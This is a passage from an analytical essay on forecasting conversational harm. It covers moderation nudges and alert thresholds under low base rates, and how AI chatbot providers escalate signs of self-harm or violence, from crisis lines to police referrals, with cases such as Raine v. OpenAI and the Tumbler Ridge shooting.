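Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, introduced a similar warning on a much larger platform. Its launch announcement (Nextdoor, 2022) describes a "Constructive Conversations Reminder" based on a model that considers a whole comment thread. If the thread shows signs of becoming heated, a message appears before a neighbour starts to write. The message encourages the neighbour to look for common ground and challenge ideas instead of people, and the neighbour can dismiss it by pressing "Got it".

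The reminder is a small burden on the person who sees it, and it isn't an accusation, since they haven't written anything yet. That makes it suitable even when the evidence is fairly weak. The drawback is that many people who see it would have been civil anyway.

Nextdoor said that the reminder reduces negative responses but gave no figure, and it appears not to have published one since. Its *Transparency Report 2022* (2023) describes the feature and gives no figure for its effect, though it does give results for two other prompts. People who saw the Kindness Reminder, which responds to offensive language in a draft, edited or withheld their post 36% of the time. For a reminder about civility during elections, the figure was nearly 30%.

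Those percentages don't show how much the prompts achieved, because people also edit and abandon drafts without being asked. A later announcement from Nextdoor (2024) gives a more useful figure. It credits the Kindness Reminder, including a new version that suggests a rewrite, with a 15% reduction in content that breaks the site's rules. But it doesn't explain what the reduction was measured against, and the prompt reacts to a draft rather than forecasting where a thread is going.

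The closest published evidence on advance reminders at Nextdoor comes from *Promoting Online Civility Through Platform Architecture* (2022). Members were less likely to report comments in groups that showed guidelines to new members than in groups that did not. This suggests that a message can help before any sign of trouble, but it does not show whether using a forecast can lead to better timing.

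### Waiting until the draft is written

A platform that controls the text box can also wait until someone has written an offensive comment, then ask them to reconsider before anyone else sees it. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) reviews two field experiments with such prompts, one on Twitter and one by OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections. Both found a substantial change in what people posted, and OpenWeb reported a 12.5% increase in civil comments.

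A system that can see drafts has one last chance to prevent an attack, so it loses less by waiting for more evidence instead of warning early. The evidence is also much stronger at the draft stage, because the system is judging a written message rather than predicting one. But someone angry enough to write an insult may ignore the prompt, and an earlier warning might have kept the argument from getting that far. A system can use both, showing a gentle reminder in a tense thread and a firmer one if the draft is hostile.

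### Field trials published in 2026

We can learn more from recent trials about what an intervention should do than about when a forecast should trigger it. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report two randomised trials on Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. Both tested filters that quietly hid offensive content from readers.

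In the first trial, from 2022, the filter could hide a comment only after a member had reported it. Views of offensive comments fell by 12%, probably because people had seen many of them by then. In the second trial, which began in 2023, a model scored posts and comments almost as soon as they appeared. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, and views of offensive comments ended up about 70% lower than in the group without the filter.

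Neither filter had a detectable effect on how much people posted or how often they posted something offensive. The filters didn't notify authors, who therefore had no new reason to write differently. Grüning and Katsaros contrast this with an earlier study on Facebook, where removing comments and notifying their authors reduced similar comments later. Hiding content quickly can protect readers, but an alert meant to calm a conversation probably has to reach someone taking part in it.

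The filters didn't reduce visits or activity either, so hiding content seems to carry little risk for the platform. It can still be unfair to someone whose harmless comment disappears, especially since they have no way of knowing it was hidden.

Other trials approached people after they had already been hostile. Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, posted automated public replies to insults on Reddit. They tried five ways of calming the situation and found that the replies could reduce the rate of insults. Expressing appreciation worked best, and some of the others did not work well. Such replies can't prevent the first insult, but they require no forecast and may prevent the next one.

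*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes private chatbot conversations with people who had posted toxic comments in seven large Reddit communities. Only 12% of those contacted responded, which may be a respectable rate for an unexpected message from a chatbot but limits how much such conversations could achieve on their own.

It may also be possible to improve conversations without predicting anything. In an experiment on a research platform, *Can Platform Design Encourage Curiosity?* (2026) found that prompting people to be curious led them to ask more questions and reduced toxicity, without lowering engagement. If a general prompt works this well, researchers need to show that using forecasts to choose when to intervene adds some benefit. They could compare reminders in threads that a model rates as risky with the same reminders in randomly chosen threads. No published trial appears to have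 done this.

### When a successful alert looks like a mistake

Once people act on alerts, the usual measures of accuracy become misleading. Suppose a system alerts a moderator to 100 conversations, 60 of which would derail if nobody stepped in. The moderator prevents half of those from derailing, so only 30 do. The system's precision appears to be 30%, although 60 of its 100 alerts were justified. If the moderator had prevented all 60 from derailing, every alert would look like a false alarm.

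Let *p* be the share of alerted conversations that would derail without any action, and *s* the share of those attacks that the action prevents. If the action never causes an attack in a conversation that would have stayed calm, the records will show

$$\text{observed precision}=p(1-s)$$

An observed precision of 30% could mean that *p* is 60% and the moderator prevents half of the attacks, or that *p* is 30% and the moderator prevents none. The operator should probably keep the first system and replace the second, but their records look the same.

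A model retrained on these records, which include many tense conversations that ended calmly, learns to give such conversations lower scores without learning that a moderator had calmed them down. It then alerts less often, and the attacks return. The same happens if an operator raises the threshold in response to the apparent false alarms.

Alerts can also cause the event they predict. If an alert brings in an administrator and an editor feels threatened and lashes out, the alert will count as a correct forecast, even if the conversation would otherwise have stayed calm. A system whose alerts provoke people could therefore seem unusually accurate.

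### Withholding some alerts at random

An operator can separate the accuracy of the forecast from the effect of the action by withholding some alerts at random. Each time its normal rule triggers an alert, the system records the alert and decides by chance whether to deliver it. The conversations with withheld alerts show how often derailment happens without any action, and comparing that rate with the rate after delivered alerts shows the effect of the action. The withheld group also provides sound data for retraining.

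In the second phase of the ConvoWizard trial, the researchers used this design to study how people wrote, but a larger trial could use it to count attacks.

Suppose that 60% of conversations derail without an alert and 50% with one. If such a trial withholds half of the alerts, it needs about 770 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. About 385 conversations would get no alert, and an alert would have prevented an attack in about 38 of them. Withholding only one alert in ten reduces this to about 21 attacks, but the trial needs about 2,100 alerts and takes almost three times as long.

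Those extra attacks happen to real people, in conversations where the operator had reason to expect trouble. The strongest justification for withholding alerts is uncertainty about whether they help, especially since some may backfire. Once there is good evidence that they help, withholding many of them becomes hard to defend.

Consent is also difficult. ConvoWizard's participants had agreed to take part, but the people they were arguing with had not. Chang and colleagues therefore ran the study with the agreement of ChangeMyView's moderators, who pinned a public announcement where any member could ask questions or raise concerns. This gave the community a say without asking each person for consent.

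An operator can learn something about the effect of alerts in less harmful ways. If moderators have time to read only 20 of the 50 conversations the system flags each day, the operator can choose at random among equally urgent ones without leaving more conversations unread. The operator could also withhold alerts only when the risk is near the level at which alerting and staying silent have about the same expected value. That limits the harm, but the results may not apply to conversations with a much higher risk.

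Another possibility is to delay a random share of alerts by one message instead of withholding them. Some attacks will come during the delay, so this can also cause harm. But it would directly measure how much an extra message of notice helps, which nobody can learn from recorded conversations where no one received an alert.

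## Setting the trigger when the harm is rare or grave

Half of the conversations in the standard derailment datasets end in an attack. On most live sites far fewer do, so a threshold that worked well in testing may produce mostly false alarms there.

### Precision when few conversations derail

Suppose 5% of a forum's 10,000 conversations derail, so that 500 contain an attack and 9,500 stay calm. Kim and colleagues measured a recall of 76.1% and a false positive rate of 34.3% for Gemma2 with a fixed threshold. If both rates hold on the forum, the system will alert correctly in about 380 conversations and wrongly in about 3,260. With base rate $\pi$, recall *R* and false positive rate *f*, its precision is

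$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R+(1-\pi)f}=\frac{0.05\times 0.761}{0.05\times 0.761+0.95\times 0.343}=10.5\%$$

The same system had a precision of 69.1% on the balanced test data. Its precision is lower on the forum because 19 conversations there stay calm for every one that derails, not because the model is worse.

The table repeats the calculation for a 1% base rate and for the deferral rule, which waits when most simulated replies suggest a recovery.

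| Base rate | Method | Correct alerts | False alerts | Missed attacks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fixed threshold | 380 | 3,260 | 120 | 10.5% |
| 5% | Deferral rule | 342 | 2,540 | 158 | 11.9% |
| 1% | Fixed threshold | 76 | 3,400 | 24 | 2.2% |
| 1% | Deferral rule | 68 | 2,640 | 32 | 2.5% |

If a moderator spends five minutes checking each alert, then at a 5% base rate the fixed threshold requires about 48 minutes of checking for every attack it catches, and at 1% it requires almost four hours.

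Deferral looks much better when attacks are rare. On balanced data, it avoided about one false alarm for each extra attack it missed, but it avoids about 19 at a 5% base rate and 98 at 1%. At 5%, deferral beats the fixed threshold whenever the benefit of a correct alert (*B*) is less than about 19 times the harm of a false one (*F*). But if *B* is less than about 7.4 times *F*, even deferral does more harm than good, and the forum would be better off with a much stricter threshold or no alerts.

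Most of the improvement comes from alerting less often. At a 5% base rate, the higher fixed threshold that matched deferral's false positive rate would catch 334 attacks, only eight fewer than deferral. At a 1% base rate, it would catch one or two fewer.

No adjustment of this size makes the alerts reliable. For half of its alerts to be correct, a system with a recall of 76.1% would need a false positive rate of 4% at a 5% base rate and 0.8% at a 1% base rate. The student volunteers who played the forecasting game had a false positive rate of 15.6% in their second round, and only about 16% of their alerts would be correct at a 5% base rate.

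The test rates may not hold on a live site, and it is hard to predict which way they would move. Unlike the paired datasets, a live site has many conversations on subjects that nobody fights about, which should be easier to recognise as calm. But Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil capped the conversations they added to the Wikipedia set at ten comments, and longer threads give a system more chances to raise a false alarm. An operator can measure the live rates by first running the system on a random sample of the site's conversations without sending alerts.

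### Correcting a score learned on balanced data

A model trained on evenly split data gives scores that are too high for a site where few conversations derail. The scores are easiest to correct as odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of derailment after a given prefix are the base-rate odds multiplied by an evidence ratio, which is how many times as common that prefix is among derailing conversations as among calm ones.

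In balanced data the base-rate odds are 1, so a calibrated score *p* has odds equal to the evidence ratio. To get the corrected risk *p′* for a live site, multiply by the site's own base-rate odds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

In the comparison with the volunteers, Gemma2's average score when it alerted was 0.72, which gives odds of 0.72/0.28, or 2.57. At a 5% base rate, multiplying those odds by 0.05/0.95 gives odds of 0.135, or a probability of about 0.12.

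| Score on balanced data | Risk at a 5% base rate | Risk at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.65 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.72 | 12% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 32% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 84% | 50% |

Applying the same correction to the balanced precision of 69.1% gives 10.5%, which matches the count of alerts above.

An operator can now compare the score with the break-even risk, *F*/(*F* + *B*). If a false alert does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should alert only when the risk is above 50%, which corresponds to a balanced score of 0.95 at a 5% base rate and 0.99 at 1%. The tuned thresholds in the 2025 benchmark averaged 0.65. A threshold of 0.65 breaks even at a 5% base rate if a correct alert does about ten times as much good as a false one does harm, and at a 1% base rate if it does about 53 times as much.

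The correction doesn't change how the model ranks conversations, so it can't help the model tell a heated argument from a dangerous one. It only shows an operator where to put the threshold. It also assumes that both derailing and calm conversations on the live site resemble those in the training data, but pairing by topic makes this partly untrue of the calm ones. If the model already overestimates the risk at tense moments, as we would expect from training on final prefixes, the designer has to fix that first, or the corrected score will still be too high.

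The appropriate base rate may also change during a conversation. In the paired datasets, about half of the conversations derail, whatever their length. On a live site, 5% of all conversations might derail, but 8% of those that reach a tenth message might. A score of 0.72 after the tenth message would then correspond to a risk of 18%, rather than the 12% calculated from the 5% base rate.

Estimating a low base rate takes many labelled conversations. A random sample of about 1,800 is enough to estimate a rate of 5% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Estimating a rate of 1% to within 0.2 points, at the same confidence level, takes about 9,500.

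### How false alarms accumulate

Because false alarms add up over a calm conversation, even a low rate per message can be far too high. With an independent 1% chance after each message, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.99^{100}=63\%$$

over 100 messages. It is 10% over ten messages and more than 99% over 500. To keep the total at 1% over 100 messages, the rate per message would have to be about 0.01%.

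Real errors aren't independent, because the prefix after message 50 contains everything in the prefix after message 49. If a model misreads a joke as a threat, it will probably misread it again after the next message. Suppose errors come in blocks, so that five consecutive messages are either all false alarms or all correct. A conversation of 100 messages then has 20 separate chances to go wrong, and the probability of at least one false alarm falls from 63% to 18%.

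Differences in false-alarm rates between conversations also matter. Suppose 90% of calm conversations never cause a false alarm, while the other 10% are blunt but friendly arguments with a 10% chance of one at every message. The average rate is still 1% per message, but after 100 messages only about 10% of calm conversations have had a false alarm, all of them blunt arguments. The same people may therefore get most of the unjustified warnings.

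The most practical remedy is to measure the total false-alarm rate directly. The designer takes calm conversations of realistic length, records the highest score in each, and sets the threshold so that only 1% of those scores exceed it. This accounts for dependence between scores without modeling it. The estimate is rough, since only ten of 1,000 calm conversations would exceed the threshold. It also fails if conversations later become longer or more heated.

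Statisticians also have corrections that work for conversations of any length. One is to divide a total allowance for false alarms among the messages. If the total is 1%, the system can allow itself a chance of

$$\frac{1\%}{k(k+1)}$$

after message *k*. These allowances add up to no more than 1% however long the conversation runs, and the limit holds whatever the dependence between messages. The drawback is that the system has to become much stricter as it goes on. It can use half of the allowance after the first message, when it knows least, but only about one in a million after the hundredth. Setting a threshold that strict would require millions of long, calm conversations. A designer could save more of the allowance for later messages, but would then have to guess when the evidence usually appears.

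Another approach is to alert when the evidence ratio first reaches 100, which raises a false alarm in at most 1% of calm conversations. The ratio's average among calm conversations can never exceed 1, because weighting each prefix by how often it occurs in those conversations cancels the ratio's denominator and leaves probabilities that add up to at most 1. If more than 1% of calm conversations reached 100, and the system stopped each one there, those conversations alone would push the average above 1. This limit on false alarms, known as Ville's inequality, does not require independent messages, unlike the usual form of Wald's sequential test.

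On the balanced scale, a ratio of 100 corresponds to a score of 0.99. If the balanced score is perfectly calibrated, a fixed threshold *T* limits false alarms to (1 − *T*)/*T* of calm conversations, whatever their length. At *T* = 0.65 that limit is 54%, too weak to be much use, and at 0.99 few attacks would trigger an alert in time. The limit no longer holds if the score is badly calibrated, so it is best treated as a target for the risk model and checked against the measured maximum scores.

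Some systems instead require several high scores before they alert, as the grooming detector from Vogt and colleagues did. If each score had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, three wrong scores in a row would occur about once in a million attempts. When errors persist from message to message, the rule still filters out brief spikes but does little about a lasting misreading.

### When the harm happens outside the conversation

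People sometimes tell AI chatbots that they want to hurt themselves or somebody else. The provider then has to decide whether to show a crisis line, ask an employee to read the conversation, or contact another person. This decision resembles derailment forecasting, but several assumptions behind the earlier methods do not hold here.

In a forum argument, the attack is a message in the thread, but the harm considered here happens outside the conversation, perhaps weeks later, and the provider may never learn of it. When a forum thread stops, the risk of derailment drops to zero, but a user who closes the app may be safe or in more danger than before.

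Without recorded outcomes, a provider can't calculate recall or check whether users with a 10% score come to harm 10% of the time. It can compare the system's flags with trained reviewers' judgements, but that measures agreement with the reviewers, who are also guessing about the future.

Warning signs may also be spread across many chats, so the provider has to follow a person instead of a single conversation, and false alarms accumulate over months of use. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat to another. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, which protects privacy but means that a danger could be missed if it develops too slowly. In OpenAI's internal tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and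 self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. The tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not whether anyone came to harm, and OpenAI did not give the baseline rates.

Talk of self-harm is much more common than any event a provider would want to forecast. OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, expressed a risk of self-harm or suicide, according to the news story *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous*. Most of them need support, but only a small share will attempt suicide in the following days.

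Serious violence against others is probably rarer still. Suppose one user in 100,000 will commit it in the coming month, or 100 people among 10 million users. An automated system that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

Human review can make such flags usable. If reviewers keep 80% of the correct flags and dismiss 99% of the false ones, 72 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises to 42%. This assumes that reviewers make different mistakes from the software, which is doubtful when both read the same ambiguous text. Reviewers would also have a large workload, about half a million cases every month for a service with 500 million users.

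The graver the harm, the lower the risk at which an alert is justified. If a correct police referral does 50 times as much good as a wrongful one does harm, the break-even risk is about 2%. But reaching 2% from a starting risk of one in 100,000 requires an evidence ratio of about 2,000, which means the user's messages must be about 2,000 times as common among people who go on to commit violence as among everyone else, including novelists, frightened people and people venting after a break-up.

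### What OpenAI does at each level of concern

The mildest response needs no human decision. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT directs a user who expresses suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. A false alarm here shows somebody a phone number they didn't need, so the threshold can be very low.

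Notices to other people came later. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that the company may, in rare cases, notify parents whose accounts are linked to a teenager's, after trained reviewers have looked at possible signs of serious self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) extends the idea to adults, who can nominate a contact in advance. ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then decide whether to send the notice.

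The strongest response is a report to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps that lead to one. Software flags an account, trained staff read the messages in context, and the most worrying cases get a more detailed investigation with structured criteria.

| Sign of risk | Response | Human review first | What another person learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses suicidal intent | Crisis line and encouragement to seek help | No | Nothing |
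| Adult with a nominated contact may be in serious danger of self-harm | Notice to the contact | Yes, usually within an hour if OpenAI meets its target | That self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no transcript |
| Teenager with a linked account shows possible acute distress | Notice to a parent | Yes | Only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety |
| User breaks the rules on violence | Ban, with a right to appeal | Yes | Usually nothing |
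| Imminent and credible risk to others | Report to the police | Yes, with a detailed investigation | Information about the user's activity |

This is an example of matching the action to the evidence. The notices to contacts reveal little, which limits the harm of a mistake. Human review adds evidence but also delay. An hour's delay matters little if the danger is weeks away, but it is too long for someone in immediate danger, so the crisis line has to appear without waiting for the reviewers.

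The system may not work as described. *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (Newsroom America, November 2026) covered a test with simulated child users by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a nonprofit. The group said ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis. Simulated accounts can't show how often the system misses real children, and the group campaigns on the issue, but its result is a serious warning that a notice described as rare may have very low recall.

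### How the criteria changed in 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, OpenAI said it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, because of the private nature of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* then set a different rule for users under 18 with suicidal thoughts. The company would try to reach their parents and, if it couldn't and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities.

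OpenAI also loosened its criteria for violence. In February 2026, its vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's minister for AI that the company had changed them several months earlier, so that a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI's wording also became firmer. In 2025 the company said that it "may" refer imminent threats, and by April 2026 it said that it notifies the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others.

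"Imminent" limits how soon the harm must come, much like a forecast of next-message risk, whereas "credible" is closer to eventual risk. A serious plan for an attack in six months may be a credible threat but not an imminent one. Under a strict reading of the rule, the provider would wait for further evidence it may never receive, especially if it has already closed the account.

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 police referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, this is roughly one referral per million users or fewer, so the threshold is evidently still high. We can't tell from the total whether it is too high.

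According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), OpenAI also announced at the same time that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such chats. These measures can stop the chatbot from feeding an obsession, and they do far less harm than a mistaken police report. But they also cut off later messages that would have shown whether the user was calming down.

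### The flagged messages in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. They also allege that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that the systems never stopped a conversation.

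OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. The flag counts and the reply are claims by the two sides, not findings by a court.

If both accounts are accurate, the software detected the danger many times, but the response stayed at the mildest level. Even a 90% threshold would have been crossed 23 times. A different threshold would have achieved little unless crossing it led to more than another referral to a crisis line.

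Repeated flags are also evidence. A system that scores each message separately treats the twentieth flag in a week like the first, and it can miss a danger that would be obvious in context. A rule based on the person's history could respond to the increase in flags. According to the complaint, the last image Raine sent received a self-harm score of 0%, despite months of earlier warning signs.

Counting flags is less reliable for heavy users, because they produce more false ones. The complaint alleges that Raine and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. At that volume, if each message independently had a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm, a harmless user would be flagged on almost half of all days. An escalation rule therefore has to depend on the rate and seriousness of flags as well as their total.

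OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might mention a crisis line at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. The risk may therefore grow just as the chatbot's responses get worse. Waiting for more evidence is then dangerous, because the chatbot keeps talking to the user in the meantime.

### The account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

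In February 2026, a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people. O'Leary confirmed that OpenAI's software had detected the perpetrator's account in June 2025. Van Dort (2026) writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees reviewed the posts, which described scenarios of gun violence. The company banned the account but didn't tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

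Some of those employees wanted to contact the police, but the company's leadership decided against it, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting relayed in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. Edelson is a law firm that represents people suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in how the decision looks.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria. This is an important admission about the old threshold, but it doesn't show that a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received the referral about eight months beforehand and then had to decide what to do with it.

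We also can't tell from one case where the threshold should be. We would need to know how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025, a number OpenAI has not published, and how many of their owners went on to hurt someone. Referring all of these accounts to the police would probably be reasonable if there were ten, but the police could not have properly investigated 50,000.

Banning a user stops the provider from helping with a plan, but it may also remove the only way anyone has to see how the plan is developing. In this case, OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered after the perpetrator's name became public.

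### What the law asks of providers

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, was one of the first state laws on the subject. According to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, it requires chatbots that interact with minors to flag suicidal thoughts and direct the user to emergency services. Of the possible responses, directing the user to help does the least harm when the alarm is false, so a provider can comply with such a duty by setting a low threshold.

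Police referrals are harder to regulate. Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, so that the decision no longer rests on each company's policy. A law could require reports above a certain level of risk, but a company penalized only for missed cases has an incentive to report too much. A sensible law would also have to consider wrongful reports and fund someone to read the justified ones.

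### Lower thresholds against privacy and trust

The first argument for lower thresholds is that a death can't be undone, while a mistaken message to a friend can usually be explained. Defenders can also point to existing professional duties. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) discusses a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT for help with a suicide note. The chatbot did not report that she was a danger to herself. Axios notes that a human therapist would have had to report it.

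The comparison is limited because a therapist knows the patient, can ask questions and can judge the answers face to face. ChatGPT's reviewers have only text, often from someone they can't identify with confidence. Their estimates should be less certain, so there is reason to use them first for actions that a user can easily correct.

A case in Florida supports earlier referral. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news report based on *USA Today*, describes a 25-year-old man who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Local police checked on the woman and found that she had saved many threatening messages from him. He pleaded guilty to three charges in August 2026 and received eight years of probation. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the referral led to evidence from outside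 the chat, which made the arrest much less likely to be a mistake.

Other cases are unresolved. Rijo describes a case in Brazil where, after a report from OpenAI, the authorities accused a farmer of planning to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies the accusation and objects that investigators received the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The Florida file also contained only the user's side. Without the chatbot's side, an answer to its question or part of a story they were writing together may look like a plan. Providers should send both sides of the conversation when they refer a user.

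Anthropic has also made such a report. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) covers a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after describing violent ideas to Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A charge is not a conviction, and neither her case nor the Brazilian one can yet be counted as a correct or false alert.

A wrongful report can lead to time in custody or a police visit that frightens or endangers someone already in distress. Privacy is a separate objection, because the software has to scan everyone's conversations to find the few that matter, and staff then read some that turn out to be harmless. Al-Sibai, in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, describes users' anger when they learned of this in 2025.

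Lower thresholds could also make people stop confiding. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the Florida case, argues that users who fear surveillance may censor themselves and hide the risks the system is meant to find. It compares this to the conflict therapists have faced since the *Tarasoff* case in California between keeping a patient's secrets and protecting a person the patient threatens.

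Suppose 1,000 people at risk confide in a chatbot, and a strict threshold identifies 300 of them, while a lower one would identify 500. If the lower threshold makes 40% stop confiding, only 600 remain, and the system finds half of them, which is 300 again. The 400 who stopped also no longer see a crisis line, so the lower threshold would do harm even if the loss were well below 40%. How many people would stop is unknown, and it probably depends on the action taken. A notice to a friend the user has chosen seems much less likely to drive people away than a possible visit from the police.

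For that reason, the argument for lower thresholds is strongest for crisis lines, human review and notices to nominated contacts. It is weaker for alerts to the police, because mistakes do more harm and trust suffers more. A provider could still drop the requirement that an attack be imminent if there is strong evidence of a real plan and the police can respond without making an arrest, such as by checking on the person under threat.

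Providers could replace some of the guesswork with measurements. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of accounts flagged, the share that reviewers confirmed, and the known outcomes of referrals. Missed cases are much harder to count. To be 95% confident that fewer than one unflagged user in 100,000 is a missed case, reviewers would have to read the private conversations of about 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged users and find no missed cases.
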